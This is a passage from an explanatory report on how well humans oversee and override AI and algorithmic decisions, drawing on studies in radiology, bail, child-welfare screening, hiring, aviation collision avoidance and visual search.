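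If the better arrangement varies, a hospital could try to choose it case by case. Gao and colleagues trained a program to choose between the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with AI. When they gave no weight to saving radiologists' time, the program scored 0.795 and 0.768 on the two findings, about 0.025 better on each than giving every case to a radiologist with AI. For the heart and chest findings, it only equalled the AI alone, even though it involved a radiologist in 79% of cases. When they gave enough weight to saving radiologists' time, the program assigned every case to the AI. The test used only 65 X-rays, so the small differences are uncertain.

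All of these analyses use one experiment on old X-rays, in which no patient's treatment depended on the answer. Radiologists may use AI differently in real practice, so records of actual overrides, such as those in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), are an important separate source of evidence.

### Letting the AI make the final decision

If people combine evidence badly, a program might combine it better. Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, tested this with 11 consultant radiologists from six London hospitals. Some brain tumours show up brightly on a scan after the patient is injected with contrast dye. The radiologists and an AI used scans taken without the dye to predict whether this would happen. Good predictions would help patients who should avoid the dye, such as those with an allergy or poor kidney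 function.

Each radiologist assessed 100 patients with and without the AI's help. The researchers also gave the AI the radiologist's prediction and stated confidence before it made its final prediction.

| Who made the final prediction | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 0.698 |
| Radiologist with AI | 0.743 |
| AI alone | 0.824 |
| AI with the radiologist's input | 0.841 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a system's accuracy on tumours that light up and on those that don't, so a system can't score well by always giving the more common answer.

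When the radiologists made the final decision, they did better with the AI than without it, but scored 8 points lower than the AI alone. When the AI made the final decision, the radiologists' opinions seem to have helped slightly. Their input reduced false alarms from about 27 to 22 per 100 tumours that did not light up, while missed cases rose from 8 to 9 per 100 that did. This favours one explanation of the meta-analysis's results, which is that people have useful information but give their own view too much weight.

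The evidence for the last step is weak, though. The gain of 1.7 points could easily be chance, because the 95% range is 0.774 to 0.874 for the AI alone and 0.791 to 0.891 for the AI with a radiologist's input. The radiologists' scores of 0.698 without AI and 0.743 with it are also less exact than they look, since the accuracies that the paper gives for the two kinds of tumour average 0.657 and 0.730.

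This arrangement is also not human oversight in the sense of the AI Act, because the radiologist cannot overrule the result. She contributes an opinion, which may not affect the AI's prediction. A hospital that wanted both the higher accuracy and a doctor responsible for the result would have to let her override the final prediction, and then measure whether her overrides undid the gain in accuracy.

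### Checking court files

The most encouraging recent result comes from law. When a company that buys unpaid debts sues a debtor who never responds, the court can rule for the company by default. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County spend about four minutes on each of these cases, although a case file averages about 55 pages. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that checks whether a case meets seven legal requirements. For each requirement, it recommends an answer and quotes the supporting passages from the file.

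Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case.

| Accuracy on each requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
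| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Students with the assistant were more accurate than those without it and about 26% faster. They also beat the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, by 1 to 3 points. This advantage was not statistically significant, so the study hasn't established complementarity. The result is still better than one would expect from the meta-analysis, because the AI alone outperformed the unassisted students throughout.

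The assistant's quotations probably helped, because students could check whether one quoted line supported the recommendation instead of searching 55 pages for the date of the last payment. The students caught most of the AI's mistakes this way, although they also accepted some that students without the assistant would have avoided.

The last row of the table shows a benefit that overall accuracy mostly hides. In 18 of the reviews, the debt buyer had requested more than its complaint allowed. Students alone caught 11 of these, and students with the assistant caught 17. Overall accuracy rose by only about half a point (the table rounds to whole points) because students with the assistant also rejected a few more valid requests. The six extra catches matter a great deal to a debtor whose wages the debt buyer can seize.

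Court staff might benefit more or less than the students did. They have more experience but less than half as much time, and they don't use the checklist the students had. The court's record is a low baseline. In a sample of 92 requests, it had rejected none on these grounds, although Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough to prevent a judgment.

### Two conditions for a gain

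A person can improve on an AI only if the person is right on some of the cases the AI gets wrong and someone can tell which cases those are. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports data on both conditions. More than 420 members of the public and GPT-5-mini, a small language model from 2025, answered questions on subjects from graduate-level science to spotting deception. The majority vote among people was correct on 49.9% of the questions, compared with 68.9% for the AI.

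On 8.9% of the questions, the AI was wrong and people were right. The other groups follow by subtraction:

- Both were right on about 41%.
- Only the AI was right on about 28%.
- Neither was right on about 22%.

Someone who always knew which answer to choose would therefore score about 78%. The researchers tried several rules for choosing, based on how confident the AI and the people were. The best rule scored 69.3%, only 0.4 points more than the AI alone, and the study was far too small to show that such a difference was real. The model's confidence was a poor guide because it was often just as high when the model was wrong. On the deception questions, it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

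Call a case disputed if either the person or the AI would be right alone, but not both. Let *a* be the share of all cases in which only the AI is right, *p* the share in which only the person is right, and *d* the share of disputed cases in which the final answer is the right one. If the final answer is always one of the two, then:

accuracy of the combination = share both get right + *d* × (*a* + *p*)

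Always following the AI gives *d* = *a* / (*a* + *p*), the share of disputed cases in which the AI is right. Always following the person gives *d* = *p* / (*a* + *p*). The combination beats both only if *d* is larger than either fraction. In the study of many tasks, the AI was right in about 76% of disputed cases, so a judge who picked the right answer in 75% of them would do slightly worse than someone who always followed the AI.

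The same calculation explains the contrast between hotel reviews and birds in the meta-analysis, assuming people's errors were independent of the AI's. On hotel reviews, the AI was right in 69% of disputed cases, but people with the AI were right in only about 60% of them. On birds, where people alone scored 81% and the AI 73%, people were right in 61% of disputed cases. With the AI's help, they were right in about 86% of those cases, so they must have been good at recognising which birds they didn't know.

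Seeing the AI's reasoning doesn't necessarily improve this kind of judgement. In another part of the study, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions it was least confident about. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Most of the benefit came from adopting the AI's right answers. People gained 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. They also tended to settle on the AI's first suggestion even when the second was correct.

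The test contained only 122 of these questions, so a small real benefit on the AI's errors is possible. The participants were also not experts, and specialists might do much better on graduate-level science. The law students in the court study could check a recommendation against a quotation from the file, while these participants often had only the AI's explanation, which can sound just as convincing when the answer is wrong.

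### What happens as the AI improves

This hypothetical table assumes that a person is right in 80% of cases and makes mistakes independently of the AI. The last column also assumes that the person picks the right answer in 75% of disputed cases, whatever the AI's accuracy.

| AI alone | Highest possible accuracy together | Disputed cases they must get right to beat both | Accuracy together at 75% |
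|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94% | 63% | 84.5% |
| 80% | 96% | 50% | 88.0% |
| 90% | 98% | 69% | 91.5% |
| 95% | 99% | 83% | about 93.3% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 96% | about 94.7% |

People and AI together can most easily beat either one alone when both are equally accurate, and this gets harder as either pulls ahead. As the AI's accuracy rises from 80% to 99%, the combination also gets more accurate, but the same human judgement goes from adding 8 points to the AI's accuracy to subtracting more than 4. Comparing the combination only with people alone would show steady progress and miss this loss.

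The table assumes that the AI's errors remain independent of people's, and they may not. A person will contribute more than the table suggests if a better AI's remaining errors are on cases that people find easy, and less if they are on cases that people also get wrong. We can't determine which is happening from accuracy figures, so researchers need to publish how often people and the AI get the same cases wrong.

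In a trial that Margondai and colleagues cite, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 did worse on a test of diagnostic reasoning than GPT-4 did alone. GPT-4 scored 92%, while doctors with access to it scored 76%, only slightly above the 74% scored by doctors without it. Margondai and colleagues conclude that because AI has improved unevenly, people should move to the parts of the work where they are still stronger. They admit that these parts keep changing, since several of the human advantages they describe shrank or disappeared while they were writing.

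Like the doctors who review DocBot, a person can still improve on a more accurate AI by overruling it only on strong evidence, but the margin for error becomes very small. In 1,000 cases, the AI with 99% accuracy makes 10 errors. Working alone, the person in the table would get 8 of those cases right, but she would also get 198 cases wrong that the AI gets right. If she overrules the AI in half of the 8 and in only 1% of the 198, she removes 4 errors and adds about 2. If she instead overrules it in 5% of the 198, she still removes 4 errors but adds about 10, so patients would be better off with the AI alone.

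## Whether human overrides are right

A person can improve on an accurate AI only in the few cases where she overrules it. Researchers have studied hotline staff, judges, managers and doctors who overruled a machine at work, and some did much better than others.

A reviewer may overrule a machine because she knows a decisive fact, like Meehl's broken leg, but she may also do so out of habit, on a passing impression, or because she has a goal other than accuracy, such as avoiding blame. Overrides look the same in the records whatever the reason, so researchers have to find out afterwards whether the reviewer or the machine was right, and often nobody knows.

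### Hotline staff and the wrong scores

The best evidence in favour of overrides came about by accident. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave the staff of its child-welfare hotline a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20, based on how likely it is that the child will have to leave home or that someone will call about the child again. Staff then decide whether to send an investigator. If the predicted risk of leaving home reached 18, the screen marked the investigation as mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

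A software fault then fed wrong values into the tool, often zeros in place of facts about the family. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores staff saw with the correct ones. Its data cover 11,802 cases from before and after the tool arrived.

Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all the cases marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate a case that should have been mandatory whatever score the screen showed, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

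The investigators' findings support the staff's judgement. Among investigated cases with a shown score between 11 and 15, more than half of those whose score was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

The staff had good evidence that was not available to the tool. They had heard the call, and they could look up the family's records, which were correct even while the tool was receiving zeros. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether staff who started after the tool was introduced would do as well.

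Staff did not ignore the tool entirely. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases in which a correct score would have made investigation mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71%, although the share of all cases they investigated stayed at about 45%. But their overrides don't necessarily show that they spotted the tool's errors. A worker who decides mainly from the call and the records will depart from wrong scores more often than from right ones, even without noticing that a score is wrong. This protects the children just as well, but staff who relied more on the tool might not have caught its errors.

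Staff were also much better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a similar accident in Maryland, where human errors produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow those too lenient for violent offences.

The study's main limitation is that a "wrong" score here means one that differs from what the tool would have produced with correct data. People who can see the original records are well placed to correct for that kind of error. They may be much worse at recognising a correctly calculated score that is a bad prediction.

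### Judges who override bail recommendations

Judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States have much less information when they decide whether to release defendants before trial. By law, they may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. An algorithm scores both risks from 1 to 6 and recommends detention when the score for new crime is 6, which happens in about 16% of cases.

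*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analysed 37,855 of these cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of them, releasing 54% of the defendants it would have detained and detaining 12% of those it would have released.

Judges' overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done if released. If a judge detains a man whom the algorithm would have released, he has no chance to miss his court date, so we can't tell from the record whether the judge was right. Of the defendants in the study, 83% went free before trial, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. The rate for all defendants would be about 13% if none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, and about 30% if all of them would have. Under such extreme assumptions, the share of judges who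 did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by using the way the court assigns cases. The 62 judges worked in shifts, and which judge a defendant got was close to chance among people arrested at the same time and place. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants. Some released nearly all of them, and their records show how nearly all defendants behave when released. The method has three steps:

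1. Plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, and extend the trend to a release rate of 100%. This gives the estimated misconduct rate if judges released everyone, which was 14.7%.
2. Repeat this for defendants below each possible risk score, to estimate the misconduct rate if the algorithm alone chose whom to release.
3. Compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge doesn't look worse merely for being lenient.

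By this measure, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Their overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although the margin of error is about 28 points either way.

The two overall rates support the result for random release, even though it sounds implausible. The misconduct rate among released defendants (15.9%) was higher than the estimated rate for all defendants (14.7%). If both rates are right, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if they had been released, so the judges would have detained safer people, on average, than they released. The 9% is very rough, because a small error in the 14.7% changes it a lot.

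### The judges who did better than the algorithm

The other 10% of judges improved on the algorithm, and luck doesn't seem to explain it. How well judges did in the first half of their cases predicted how well they did in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after the researchers allowed for chance. The better judges did not override more or less often than the others, and they had similar experience and politics. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but no other background mattered.

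The better and weaker judges used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable change in misconduct. These overrides are a clear example of noise, because another person's crime is not evidence about the defendant.

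The judges had little chance to learn anything decisive. They generally decided from a short report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant questions. The hotline staff had heard the caller and could search the records, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

The two studies also use different standards. De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly compared the staff's decisions with a corrected score, while Angelova and colleagues compared the judges' decisions with how defendants behaved. The hotline staff might look worse or better if their decisions could be compared with what an investigator would have found in the cases they dropped.

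### Overrides that serve another aim

A judge who overrides an accurate recommendation may have a goal other than accuracy, and Angelova and colleagues tested several such explanations. When they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm, so the weaker judges were not just concentrating on the most serious crimes. The weaker judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness either, because the judges who made more accurate decisions also tended to treat white and non-white defendants of equal risk more similarly.

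Fear of blame may affect when people override algorithms. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing competitive partisan elections were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before an election. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, and there is no obvious reason the algorithm's advice would deserve more trust in the weeks before a vote.

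Recommendations can also make a decision easier to defend. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks this may be because a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can point to that advice if the person commits a crime. If so, some judges follow the algorithm to protect themselves, which is also why others override it.

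### Managers who override hiring tests

Managers in 15 firms did no better than most of the judges. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied what happened when these firms introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers learned whether each applicant scored in the top, middle or bottom group but could still hire whomever they liked, according to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*. The firms introduced the test gradually, across 131 locations according to an earlier version of *Discretion in Hiring*, so the researchers could compare hires made with and without it.

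New employees stayed about 15% longer when managers had applicants' test results. But managers ended up with worse hires if they overruled the test more often than other managers with similar applicants.

Outcomes are missing here too, because nobody knows how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. Comparing managers gets around part of the problem. If most exceptions rested on good private information, the managers who made more of them should have made hires at least as good as other managers did. Their hires were worse on average, though some managers may have overruled the test wisely.

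Managers may also have made some of the exceptions to fill vacancies, which NBER points out was their main duty. A manager who is short of staff may prefer a weaker applicant who can start right away, even if that applicant is likely to leave sooner.

Doctors who depart from guidelines have a mixed record. Angelova and colleagues cite one study of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which most departures had no measurable justification. In another study, doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they knew more. Expert knowledge may justify ignoring a general rule, but we can't assume that everyone who ignores one has that knowledge.

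### Adjusting a number

When the machine's output is a number, such as a price or a dose, a reviewer can change it in the right direction and still make it worse. If an estimate is 5 points too low, raising it by 3 leaves it 2 points too low, but raising it by 12 leaves it 7 points too high. A change in the right direction reduces the error only if it is smaller than twice the error. Good reviewers should therefore make large changes to very wrong estimates and small changes, or none, to nearly right ones.

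Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova found the opposite in an experiment they summarise in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs). In 2021, they asked 292 students at the Swiss university ETH to use short personal profiles to predict how other people had done on a maths test. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. Both sources gave almost the same estimate for each profile, and the students knew that both were equally accurate on average.

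Students who had to accept the estimate unchanged chose the model 66% of the time. Letting students adjust the estimate raised this by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate, although the loss on the model's estimates alone was small enough to be chance. The students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and tended to change them less when they did.

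Giving people the power to correct an algorithm made them more willing to use it but did not improve the results. But the students probably had no information beyond the profiles, and nobody had trained them for the task. They were more like reviewers who have only the algorithm's inputs than like the hotline staff.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Hospitals keep detailed records of how often doctors overrule AI, but these records rarely show who was right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* covers 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists at eight sites of one US health system. The scans are used to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung arteries. Between 2019 and 2022, the sites introduced software that flags suspected clots.

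Radiologists agreed with the software on 84% of the scans where it flagged a clot and 97% of those where it found none. This difference mostly reflects how rare clots are, though the study interprets it as a sign that radiologists accept negative results more readily than positive ones. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in only about 10% of scans, so even if their diagnoses were unrelated to the software's results, they would agree with about 90% of its negative results and only about 10% of its positive ones.

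The numbers of disagreements give a different picture. Per 10,000 scans with an AI result, they were:

| | Radiologist diagnoses a clot | Radiologist finds no clot |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags a clot | 892 | 174 |
| AI finds no clot | 157 | 8,777 |

Radiologists overruled the software almost equally often in each direction. Review removed 331 errors per 10,000 scans if the radiologists were right all 331 times, and added 331 if they were wrong every time. The agreement rates would be about 84% and 97% either way. These rates also give no information about the scans on which the radiologist and the software made the same mistake.

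Radiologists rejected about 30% of the software's positive flags in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned from patients' later results that the flags were usually right, or they may have checked them less carefully. They may also have accepted more flags because they feared liability for a missed clot. The agreement data fit all three explanations.

Even after five years, some radiologists rejected about half of the flags, while others rejected hardly any. If they read similar scans, at least one of these groups was making many mistakes, but the records don't show which. Some may have given the AI too little weight, as radiologists did in the X-ray experiment described earlier.

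### Why follow-up scans do not settle it

Some patients had a second scan within 30 days, which might suggest whether the radiologist or the software was right the first time. When only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot on the first scan, both the radiologist and the software found none on 54% of the second scans. When the radiologist had rejected the software's flag, both found no clot on 65% of the second scans and both found one on 31%.

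However, only 1,375 of 35,896 patients (3.8%) had a second scan, and there had been no disagreement about most of them. The percentages imply that about 48 had a clot that only the radiologist had diagnosed and about 26 had a flag that the radiologist had rejected. Doctors presumably ordered another scan because a patient was still ill or the first result was in doubt, so patients without a second scan may have been quite different.

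The second scan may also contradict a correct first diagnosis because the patient's condition has changed. If the radiologist diagnosed a clot, the patient probably received blood thinners, and the clot may have dissolved. If the radiologist rejected the AI's flag, the patient may have had no clot at first and developed one later.

The study's figures imply that radiologists rejected the software's flags for roughly 500 patients, and that in about 8 of the 26 who had a second scan, both the radiologist and the software then saw a clot. Even if those 8 clots were there all along, the share of rejections that were mistakes could be anywhere from about 2% (if no other patient had a clot) to 97% (if every patient without a second scan had one). The same problem arises with the detained defendants, and perhaps the same solution would work here. The researchers plan to use the nearly random assignment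 of patients to radiologists to measure how AI affects diagnostic skill and patients' health.

### A test for knowledge that the machine lacks

A test can sometimes show whether experts know anything useful that an algorithm doesn't use, even if they are less accurate overall. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents such a test and applies it to emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. A standard risk score uses nine facts about the patient, such as pulse and blood pressure, but leaves out others, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners.

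The data covered 3,617 patients at three hospitals. Alur and colleagues counted an admission as right if the patient later needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or came back within that time. By this standard, doctors were right 55% of the time. A rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time. The doctors admitted 99% of the patients who needed to be in hospital and the rule would have admitted 98%, but the doctors also admitted more people who didn't need to be there.

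That comparison seems to favour the score. To find out whether the doctors knew anything extra, the test works as follows:

1. Pair up patients who are identical, or as close as possible, on all nine facts.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' two decisions.
3. Count the errors after the swaps, and repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times.
4. Check how often the swapped decisions are as good as the real ones.

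If the doctors know nothing beyond the nine facts, swapping their decisions within a pair should help as often as it hurts, because the two patients look the same on those facts. A swap makes a difference only if the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of them turned out to need admission. Of 1,000 identical pairs, 44 met both conditions. Swapping would have added errors in 42 of them and removed errors in 2. Chance would almost never produce such an uneven split, so the doctors must have known something relevant that the score left out.

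The result does not show that the doctors should overrule the score whenever they disagree with it. An expert can have useful information and still lose more accuracy through inconsistency than the information adds. Angelova and colleagues separated the two effects by building a model that predicted the judges' release decisions from the facts the original algorithm used, leaving out private information and passing moods. The better judges outperformed this model, so the other things they considered helped. The weaker judges did worse than the model, so they would have done better by consistently applying their usual habits to the facts the algorithm used and ignoring everything else.

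Alur's test has limits too. It assumes that the decision doesn't change the outcome, which is doubtful if staying in hospital prevents a death. It also works poorly when an algorithm uses so many facts that no two cases are alike, as with an X-ray. Researchers can then pair cases to which the AI gave the same score, and test whether the expert adds anything to that particular AI. A positive result would justify finding out what the experts know. If they are taking account of blood thinners, the hospital may do better to add blood thinner use to the score than to rely on each doctor to remember it.

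### When there is no time to find out who is right

Some disagreements leave no time to weigh evidence, so an institution has to decide in advance which instruction people should follow. Aviation authorities did this after two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002.

A Russian passenger jet and a cargo jet both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. A controller in Zurich noticed late that the jets were in danger of colliding and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both jets descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

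The controller was working alone at two screens that night, and maintenance had disabled part of his warning system and his main telephone lines. He didn't know what TCAS instructions either crew had received. German investigators found that international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory about what pilots should do when a controller and TCAS gave conflicting instructions. Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS.

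The rules now clearly require pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system TCAS even if a controller tells them to do the opposite. The systems on the two aircraft communicate and choose opposite directions, so they have better information than the controller, who sees slightly old radar positions and may not know what TCAS has advised. Overriding TCAS is also unusually dangerous because the other crew is relying on both aircraft to follow it. Even a pilot whose judgement is good on average could override it and move towards the other aircraft.

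Pilots may still disregard TCAS if following it would endanger the aircraft, and a warning that they are about to hit the ground takes priority. These exceptions require specific evidence of another danger, so a controller's instruction or a pilot's hunch about the other aircraft is not enough.

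## How workload and rare errors affect checking

Most people who check AI output get no warning of a mistake, whereas a pilot gets a loud one when TCAS detects danger. Reviewers look for occasional mistakes in a long run of mostly correct outputs, often with more cases than they have time to check. Psychologists have found three reasons why people do this badly: attention fades over a long watch, people miss more targets when targets are rare, and seeing a recommendation first affects how a reviewer looks for evidence.

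### Long watches

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours and report whenever it jumped further than usual. They missed more of these longer jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call the ability to keep up this kind of attention "vigilance".

Mackworth's result applies most directly to someone monitoring a running system, such as an engineer who watches an AI agent's actions scroll past, and less directly to a radiologist or a lawyer. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the signals in vigilance experiments appear only briefly, but a scan stays on the screen until the expert moves on. If her attention lapses for a few seconds, she can look again.

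A related problem is complacency, or monitoring an automated system too little because it usually works. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that both experts and novices become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention. An engineer who answers email while an AI agent runs is therefore a poor safeguard, even if she knows the system well.

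### Rare errors

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched cluttered images for targets, a task similar to checking baggage X-rays for knives. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and his co-authors suggested that after correctly answering "nothing here" many times, people give up each search sooner, often before they would have found a target.

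Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, but let half the participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. Twenty young adults each searched 1,400 pictures of everyday objects for a tool, such as a hammer.

| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed, no corrections | Tools missed, corrections allowed | False alarms, no corrections |
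|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% | 0.70% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% | 0.22% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% | 0.06% |

When people could correct themselves, the rarity of tools had no statistically detectable effect on how often they missed them. Many of the misses were hasty key presses by people who realised a moment later that they had seen a tool. This is encouraging where a reviewer can take back an approval, but it doesn't help if the AI system has already acted on it by sending an email or deleting a file.

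False alarms fell as tools became rarer. At a prevalence of 2%, a volunteer who searched 1,000 pictures without corrections would miss about 6 of the 20 tools and raise 0.6 false alarms, making about 7 errors. If she had searched as she did when half of the pictures contained tools, she would have missed only 2 but raised about 7 false alarms, making about 9 errors. In signal detection terms, rarity seems to have made people demand more evidence before answering "yes". That lowered the total number of errors, but it makes airport screening worse, because a missed gun matters far more than a needless bag search.

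Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect extended to radiology. Radiologists spent 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while the volunteers spent less than three seconds on a picture. An earlier study of radiologists had also found no significant effect of rarity.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases together, so half the cases in that session had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in the later session. This is strong evidence because the cases were the same both times, although radiologists may also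 have tried harder in a special session.

Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* reports that screening misses about 20% to 30% of breast cancers and attributes perhaps half of those misses to the cancers' rarity. It adds that people have little voluntary control over this effect, so reminding a reviewer that the work is important probably won't remove it.

The rarity of each kind of target also affects how often people miss it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

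A high overall catch rate can hide the fact that a reviewer misses most of the rare, dangerous errors. Suppose an AI that summarises medical records makes 50 errors per 1,000 summaries, of which 49 are wrong dates and one is a missing allergy. If a reviewer catches 92% of the wrong dates and has a 27% chance of catching the missing allergy, her overall catch rate is about 91%, even though she will usually miss the error most likely to kill someone.

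### Seeing the AI's answer first

People who use automated advice can make errors of omission or commission. A radiologist makes an error of omission if she overlooks a tumour because the software didn't mark it, and an error of commission if she reports a harmless shadow as a tumour because the software marked it. Automation bias can cause both errors, even in someone who examines the whole scan. If the software marks a possible tumour in one corner, she may look there for signs of a tumour and give less weight to evidence against one.

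*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They used BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast scans. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
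|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. They also changed about 18% of the correct ones to wrong ones. With 30% of suggestions wrong, as in the set of 40, the formula for errors after review gives an error rate of about 29%, hardly better than accepting every suggestion. For the inexperienced radiologists it gives 38%, so their review made the results worse. Some of these errors may matter little to patients, because a rating one category too high counts as wrong even if it leads to the same care.

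*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying these percentages to practice, because the AI was simulated and the researchers chose its error rate. Radiologists may behave differently with a real tool that is wrong less often. The percentages also compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so the 37-point gap among very experienced radiologists includes any help they got from the right ones.

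A randomised trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how doctors respond to faulty advice from a language model. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

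Doctors with error-free advice got the main diagnosis right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors with some faulty advice. If the errors did not affect the three cases with sound advice, the second group must have been right in only about 62% of the cases with faulty advice. Looking at the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of doctors in each group did. Twenty hours of training did not prevent faulty advice from lowering accuracy. The trial doesn't show that training is useless, though, because every doctor had received it and there was no untrained group for comparison. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but that matters less than usual because the researchers chose the errors.

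Explaining the AI's answer may not help much either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which clinicians who received systematically biased AI predictions were right 61.7% of the time. Adding explanations raised this to 63.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Some experts resist bad advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers gave a rating of unremarkable 63% of the time without seeing the AI's marks, but only 23% of the time with them. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time in both conditions. Each condition had only 30 ratings, so this is weak evidence that bad advice doesn't affect experts.

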